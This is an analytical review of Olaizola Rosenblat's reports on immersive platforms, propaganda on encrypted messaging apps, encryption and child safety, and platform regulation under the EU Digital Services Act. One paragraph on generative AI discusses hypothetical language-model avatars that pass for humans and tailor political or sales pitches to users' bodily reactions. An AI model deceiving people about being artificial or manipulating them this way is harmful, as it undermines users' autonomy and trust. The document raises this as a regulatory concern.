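In its summary of *Reality Check*, the Center predicted that 3D would eclipse the 2D internet "in the near future". Olaizola Rosenblat was a little more careful in the report. She called a densely populated virtual universe a long-term ambition, but thought it realistic that 3D would soon start to overtake flat screens. She pointed to heavy investment by large companies and to projections that the "metaverse", a network of virtual worlds, would be worth between $1 trillion and nearly $22 trillion in 2030. Those projections vary too widely to be very informative. She also noted that Meta's VR division had lost more than $21 billion since the start of 2022.

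In late 2026 most people still use the internet on flat screens, so the forecast was wrong about the timing. Slower adoption weakens the warning she quotes from Rosenberg that companies could track billions of people through immersive platforms, but it makes little difference to the privacy of someone who already wears a headset. It has also given lawmakers more time to prepare than she expected.

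### How campaigns use private messaging

*Covert Campaigns* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Trauthig and Woolley, 2024) examined how political operatives manipulate voters through messaging apps, which by then had billions of users. Samuel Woolley had founded the propaganda research lab at the University of Texas at Austin where Inga Trauthig was head of research. The three interviewed operatives in 17 countries, surveyed more than 4,500 messaging app users in nine countries, and consulted cryptographers and other experts.

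End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and intended recipients can read it, not the company that runs the app. Three of the four apps in the study encrypt only part of what they offer, as the table shows. Metadata is information about a message or its sender, such as a phone number, rather than the text itself.

| App | Users in 2024 | What end-to-end encryption covers | Largest group chat |
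|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | More than 2 billion | Everything except channels and metadata | 1,024 members |
| Telegram | More than 900 million | Only one-to-one "secret chats", which users must switch on | 200,000 members |
| Viber | About 800 million | Individual chats, group chats and one-to-one calls | 250 members, but "communities" have no limit |
| Signal | About 40 million | All messages and metadata | 1,000 members |

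Campaigns start building networks of groups months or years before an election. Operatives join existing groups, including non-political ones, and gather phone numbers door to door or from data brokers. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a poster offered voter registration through a QR code, but the code led to the website of a politician from a far-right party, which asked visitors for their phone numbers.

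Once the groups are in place, operatives send the same material through several features of the app so that voters keep seeing it. In *Political Propaganda Runs Wild on Messaging Apps*, Olaizola Rosenblat and Trauthig describe how propagandists in Mexico impersonated respected news outlets on WhatsApp channels, which broadcast one way to an unlimited audience. The people behind one fake channel copied the news site Animal Político and got WhatsApp to verify the channel. They forwarded its posts to group chats, where a "view channel" link under each post brought in more followers. The channel later disappeared, probably after somebody reported it.

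Before India's 2024 election, official WhatsApp channels of the ruling BJP posted anti-Muslim videos that urged people to vote for Prime Minister Narendra Modi. WhatsApp could read the posts because it does not encrypt channels, and it removed them within hours. By then users had forwarded the videos to encrypted chats, where the company could not find them.

The interviews are good evidence of these methods because the operatives had used them, but weaker evidence that the methods worked, because operatives sell their services and want to look effective. The people behind the fake Mexican channel, for example, used its popularity to advertise to local politicians. The Quint, an Indian news site, reports that over 52% of users in countries like India said content from strangers on these apps had influenced their political views. That figure depends on users' own judgment, may include the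 influence of true content, and doesn't measure how many votes the propaganda changed.

### Limiting abuse without reading messages

WhatsApp has restricted forwarding since 2018. Users can send a forwarded message to five chats at a time, or to only one if it has already passed through five or more forwards. The company can enforce these limits without reading the message. Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues give WhatsApp some credit but cite 2019 research that found the limits slowed viral messages in India and Brazil without stopping them. In a 2023 study, some users took the label on forwarded messages as a sign that the content was important. Viber and Telegram had no forwarding limits.

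The most ambitious of the report's 11 recommendations is to split each app into a private part and a public part. Individual chats and small groups would have end-to-end encryption, while the company would moderate channels and other broadcasting features as strictly as mainstream social media. The report also recommends that companies limit how fast anyone can open new accounts and check who is behind large channels. Users could send doubtful messages to independent fact-checkers through "tiplines", which leaves encryption intact because the recipient can already read the message. The report advises governments not to make companies scan encrypted messages or trace them back to the first sender.

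These measures suit propaganda because propagandists need a large audience. They also depend on companies doing the checks well, which WhatsApp failed to do when it verified the fake Animal Político. Their effect on other users depends on how small a "small group" would have to be. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, community organisers used WhatsApp to plan protests, and a low limit on encrypted groups would have made that harder. Encryption gave them only partial protection, since security forces stopped people and looked through their phones.

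In March 2026 Olaizola Rosenblat asked lawmakers to make a similar division. In *Disinformation on Private Messaging Platforms Requires New Regulatory Approach*, Zuegel and Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) presented the findings of a Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) report that her Center had supported. They proposed attaching legal duties to features instead of whole apps, which her gaming group also recommended to France. A searchable channel would have duties because it can reach a large audience, while a private encrypted chat would have none. They called the European Commission's decision to apply the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act to WhatsApp Channels a first step.

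A WhatsApp group of 1,000 strangers is harder to classify because it has the same encryption as a family chat, but a message in it reaches as many people as a small broadcast. Lawmakers could still require limits on forwarding or on how quickly such groups grow, but requiring the company to remove false messages would also mean requiring it to read them.

### The child safety objection

These proposals do not affect one-to-one chats, where much child abuse begins. *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*, by Raghavan, Ferraro and other lawyers at Crowell & Moring, describes a New Mexico verdict against Meta that has raised doubts about whether platforms with young users can keep encryption on by default. According to a Reuters report it cites on evidence from the trial, Meta executives had warned internally that encrypting Facebook and Instagram messages could sharply reduce the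 company's reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases.

Encryption does not necessarily rule out effective moderation, although police have sometimes argued that it does, according to *Content Moderation on End-to-End Encrypted Systems*, a legal analysis. A recipient can always report a message to the company. But a child may not recognise grooming or may be too frightened to report it, and most of the harassed players in Olaizola Rosenblat's gaming survey had not reported the harassment to the game company.

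She has good reason to oppose compulsory scanning. A government could order a company to use the same scanning system to search for dissent, and the people most at risk would be those who now depend on encryption. Her argument is weaker as a defence of encrypting every service by default. On Instagram, adults can find and contact children they don't know. Leaving encryption off for children's accounts there would not make Signal less secure for a journalist. That approach would fit her view that rules should depend on what a feature allows people to do.

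### Generative AI

*Reality Check* briefly discusses generative AI, though none of Olaizola Rosenblat's four reports for the Center is about it. She takes up Rosenberg's idea of "Virtual Spokespeople", avatars run by a language model that could pass for humans and adapt their sales pitch or political message to a user's bodily reactions. Rosenberg proposes a legal duty to disclose that the avatar is artificial. Disclosure alone may not be enough, since people can find an argument persuasive even when they know a machine produced it. Olaizola Rosenblat's proposed limits on bodily data would also reduce the information the avatar could use.

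AI has since become part of ordinary messaging apps, and WhatsApp already had a chatbot in 2024. Zuegel and Olaizola Rosenblat want companies to separate AI functions clearly from private messaging. A chatbot usually has to process a message on a company's computers to answer it, so users need to know when they are no longer in a private conversation. Strict separation would make it less convenient to translate or summarise a chat with AI, and some users would probably accept less privacy for that convenience.

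## How does she think governments should regulate platforms, and how does the EU's law measure up?

Olaizola Rosenblat wants governments to regulate platforms' design and to make companies disclose more about how they work. She would let governments order the removal of speech only if it is illegal or the law defines it precisely. She set out this position in the April 2025 guide to online safety laws. Of the laws she and her co-authors compared, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to this position, though its broadest duties could put pressure on lawful speech.

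### How the guide sorts 26 regulations

Starting from existing databases of internet laws, Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues selected 26 regulations, split each into separate requirements, and grouped the recurring ones into the guide's four categories. Of the 26 regulations, 11 come from eight US states and 15 from the EU and ten countries. Most combine several approaches, so a law can appear in more than one category, and the DSA appears in all four.

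The guide covers only democracies but still includes some poor models, such as the Texas and Florida laws that stop platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they express. The authors think US courts will probably strike these laws down. The guide is most useful as a catalogue of options, because it compares what laws require and can't show which approach has reduced harm.

### Four kinds of duty

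Content duties require platforms to remove certain material. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content, for example, a service has one hour to remove material after a national authority orders it to. The authors accept that governments need such powers against specific illegal material, but object when governments extend them to material that is harmful but legal. Seven of the jurisdictions, including the UK, Australia and Texas, require platforms to act against such material without waiting for a report or an order. A company that fears a penalty will delete too much. Countries also disagree about what should be illegal, and moderators can't keep up with the amount people post.

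Design duties require platforms to change the product itself. Louisiana, for example, bars platforms from letting adults send direct messages to minors unless the two are already connected. Such a rule can prevent harm without anyone having to judge what people say. But it helps only if the feature contributes to the harm, and the authors say that research on such links is in its infancy. Companies hold some of the missing evidence, because they routinely test how changes to their products affect users. A rule that protects only minors also requires a platform to find out which users are minors.

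Transparency duties require companies to reveal how they operate. Texas, for example, requires services to explain how their algorithms rank and filter what minors see, and which personal data the algorithms use. Outsiders can then look for problems, but a company can disclose a problem without fixing it. Regulators have also left companies so much choice over what to measure that some reports are biased or uninformative.

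Procedural duties are the least controversial, because they mostly hold companies to their own promises. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code requires services that children are likely to use to enforce their published rules. Other laws let users appeal when a platform deletes a post, or require companies to write risk assessments, which describe how a service may harm people and what the company will do about it. These duties are often vague. A duty to run an effective complaints system means little until a regulator specifies details such as how fast the company must reply.

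### Two rules under the human rights test

A duty to remove vaguely defined "harmful" content usually fails the human rights test of legality, legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. In Singapore, authorities can order platforms to block "egregious" content, including posts that advocate conduct that might endanger public health. Protecting public health is a legitimate aim, but someone who recommends a week-long fast can't know whether the post counts as egregious, so the rule is too vague to meet the legality requirement. If platforms also had to look for such posts themselves, they would probably delete the doubtful ones, including many that harm nobody. The rule would then restrict more speech than necessary.

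New Zealand's law shows that legislators can define harm more tightly. A court can order a post's removal if its author meant to hurt someone, a reasonable person in the victim's position would expect it to cause harm, and it did. The drawback is that the court can't order removal until the victim has been harmed.

The DSA's rule on feeds largely avoids the problem. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to predict what someone will want to see). The rule doesn't single out any opinion or require platforms to remove posts, and users can keep the personalised feed.

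A similar rule could face a challenge in the United States, where companies argue that ranking posts is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases over the Texas and Florida laws back to lower courts and indicated that the First Amendment protects much of the moderation behind feeds such as Facebook's. The guide distinguishes ranking instructions that depend on content, such as promoting posts about sport, from neutral ones, such as ranking posts by the number of comments. According to the guide, governments can regulate the neutral ones.

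### What she asks of regulators

Only one of the guide's eight recommendations concerns removing content. Another is that platforms disclose information about their recommender systems, user data and moderation, with outside audits and access for vetted researchers. The authors also want regulators to crack down on "dark patterns", which Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues describe in the Just Security version as interfaces that trick people into buying or signing up for something. They want all users to have more control over their feeds, privacy and safety settings.

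Two recommendations deal with enforcement. Regulators should spell out what makes a risk assessment or complaints system adequate, and an independent, well-funded agency should enforce the rules. The authors would allow bans on whole platforms only as a last resort, and prison sentences for employees only in clear criminal cases.

The remaining three are that large platforms should have heavier duties than small ones, that laws should not accidentally leave out gaming services, and that regulators should work with privacy and competition authorities and with other countries.

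The authors want governments to wait for better evidence before imposing detailed design rules, such as limits on notifications. In the meantime, they suggest a general duty to design services with safety in mind. That duty is hard to reconcile with their objection to vague content rules, because a company can't easily know in advance what "safe" design requires and might remove controversial material as a precaution. They recognise the ambiguity and ask regulators to publish standards and accept limits on their powers.

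### Would the evidence come too late?

Waiting for evidence could leave today's children unprotected. *To protect kids online, don't ban them from social media*, an article from the US privacy group EPIC, argues that companies have strong profit incentives to capture children's attention and that lawsuits over addictive design may take many more years. The user controls that the guide recommends introducing first may not help much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that documents released in US litigation show TikTok's own teams expected its time-management tools to do little about harmful use by minors.

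Governments should need stronger evidence for rules that place a greater burden on users. Switching off notifications at night is a small burden and easy to reverse, so moderate evidence should be enough, but closing millions of accounts requires much stronger evidence.

Olaizola Rosenblat was still cautious about intervention in October 2025, but has since become more willing to support it. She contributed to *Feedback to the European Commission's Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment*, in which Sas, Krack and colleagues (2025) objected to the term "addictive" design. They cited research suggesting that gaming disorder is often a way of coping with existing mental health problems, and they wanted evidence about specific features before any intervention.

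In 2026 she and Jonathan Bellack, a former Google executive, wrote *Before we ban kids from social media completely*, an opinion article for Live Science. They match each harm to the features they think enable it.

| Harm | Features they link to it | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation | Public profiles, recommendations that surface them, easy messaging from adults | Keep children away from some of these features, and adult strangers out of children's spaces |
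| Cyberbullying | Pseudonymous accounts, group chats that add people without permission | The same measures |
| Unsuitable content | None in particular, since children react differently | Leave more of the decisions to parents |
| Compulsive use | Infinite scroll, autoplay, unpredictable notifications, algorithmic feeds | Restrict the features for everyone, or turn them off unless an adult opts in |

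These links are plausible, but the article does not estimate how much harm each change, such as safer profiles or messaging, would prevent. It cites 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, which shows only the scale of the problem.

### Age checks and adults' freedom

The guide recommends that governments extend design protections to all users instead of requiring age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. More accurate methods need more personal data. Louisiana already lets platforms choose between making reasonable efforts to verify ages and giving everyone the protections meant for minors.

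The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, warns that age verification bills would make services collect sensitive data, including government IDs and biometrics, from all users. Supporters reply in Senate Democrats' *Frequently Asked Questions* that platforms often already know their users' ages and that checks can protect privacy by using little data. Whether the checks protect privacy depends on the companies doing them. Fortune (2026) reported that hackers had recently exposed the data of people on platforms that used outside verification software.

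Protections for everyone can also restrict adults, to a degree that depends on the feature. An adult loses little if videos no longer play automatically. But if Louisiana's messaging rule applied to all users, nobody could message a stranger, including a journalist trying to reach a new source. For features that encourage compulsive use, Bellack and Olaizola Rosenblat suggest letting adults opt back in, as New York's SAFE for Kids Act does. The platform would then have to check the age of anyone opting in, because otherwise children could do so too. Her approach would therefore reduce the number of age checks but not eliminate them.

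In its June 2025 feedback on the EU's draft guidelines for protecting minors under the DSA, her Working Group on Gaming and Regulation supported mandatory age verification for material legally restricted to adults. For medium-risk services, it wanted age checks only if no less restrictive measure would work. It also asked that users be able to challenge a mistaken estimate of their age.

The European Commission published the final guidelines on July 14, 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes DSA Guidelines on the Protection of Minors Online*. In *The Commission's approach to age assurance*, Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) argued that the guidelines overstated how proportionate age checks are and neglected important data protection concerns. This criticism suggests that the group's caution had limited effect.

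Bellack and Olaizola Rosenblat want governments to regulate age verification the way they regulate drug and building safety, since users can't see what a company does with a photo of their passport. Expert committees would set the standards and revise them regularly. Inspectors would test each system before release, and companies would pay for the supervision. Any country that adopts an age limit would be sensible to require this, though it would take time to set up.

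### Age limits since 2025

Many governments are turning to age limits, the measure she would try last. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on December 10, 2025, the planned date given in Brookings' *How will bans on social media affect children*. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Social media bans and the problem of one size fits all policy* counts at least 42 countries that are considering, proposing or introducing age restrictions.

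In September 2026 the European Commission proposed its own limits in the EU KIDS Act. Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that platforms could not give accounts to children under 13, and that children would have to be 15 to have an independent account. Children aged 13 and 14 could use "mini accounts" set up by their parents for at most an hour a day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* that the proposal would also switch off AI chatbots for minors. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve it.

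The proposal includes design duties, which she favours, but it imposes the age limit at the same time. She and Bellack argue that, under human rights law, a government should first show that changing features or expanding parental controls would not be enough. They point to Indonesia and Canada, which are requiring platforms to meet safety criteria before children can create accounts. Their argument against starting with a ban is strong, but they set no deadline for companies to comply and no measure of failure, so a company could put off a ban for years by making small improvements.

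Both approaches have gained ground in the United States. Juries in two trials found Meta and Google liable for design-related harm to children, the International Center for Law & Economics reports. In July 2026 Nebraska began enforcing a law that requires built-in safeguards for minors, according to The Regulatory Review's *Access Bans and Safety by Design*. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Adults therefore have a weaker right to avoid such checks than they did when she published the guide, at least for pornography.

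### How the DSA measures up

The DSA reserves its heaviest duties for services with more than 45 million users in the EU. These services must study the "systemic risks" they create, reduce those risks, submit to independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. No other law in the guide's sample requires both audits and researcher access. The DSA also has the sample's most extensive rules on transparency reports and fair moderation procedures. The guide recommends enforcement by an independent agency, but under the DSA the European Commission, the EU's political executive, supervises the largest services.

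Nineteen of these services began publishing their risk assessments in November 2024, according to *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025). The guide, relying on a review by Tim Bernard, describes the assessments as varying considerably in detail and rigour. Later reviews were harsher. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) examined three rounds of assessments for *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* (2026). *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, a summary from the digital rights network EDRi, concludes that the assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency in their current form. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found, for instance, that YouTube listed screen-time limits without describing whether they reduce compulsive use.

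These results support the objection that transparency changes little, at least when companies report on themselves. The documents about TikTok's time-management tools, which came out through litigation, revealed more. Access to companies' internal evidence may therefore achieve more than longer reports. In its paper on data access, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Feedback for the European Commission on the draft Delegated Regulation* (2025), the gaming group asked for complete risk assessments instead of the public versions, and for the results of companies' own product tests.

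The Commission has also begun to penalize breaches of disclosure duties. By February 2026, it had made its first non-compliance decision under the Act, fining X in part for failing to give researchers access to public data (Peers, 2026).

The guide describes a different concern, raised by others, that Articles 34 to 36 could put platforms under pressure to ban posts that no law prohibits. The risks in Article 34 include harm from legal content, and Article 35 lists changes to a platform's terms of service among the possible remedies. Article 36 lets the Commission demand action in a crisis. The guide notes that, as of April 2025, nobody had put these provisions into practice.

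del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025), in *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance*, take the danger more seriously and call the DSA prone to misuse in its current form. Olaizola Rosenblat and her co-authors could have pressed the point harder. They criticise other countries' vague content rules in the main text but leave this problem to a note in the appendix.

The Commission has since used the Act against product features, which is closer to what she recommends. In July 2026 it issued a preliminary finding against Meta over addictive design. Meta can still contest it before any final decision. Sas and colleagues doubted that regulators could define "addictive" design clearly enough to enforce a rule against it, and this case will test whether they can.

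The DSA covers games less fully than her Center first suggested. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *European Regulators Need to Scrutinize the Online Video Game Industry* (2024) stated too broadly that the Act required all game companies with European customers to manage illegal and harmful content. As Sas and colleagues later explained, many games do not count as "online platforms" under the Act, and only the largest services have to give researchers access to data. When the gaming group wrote its paper on data access, Roblox had just over 30 million monthly users in Europe, too few for the strictest duties. In its response to the proposed KIDS Act, the Working Group on Gaming and Regulation asked for clearer obligations for games on age assurance, parental controls, recommender systems and purchases.
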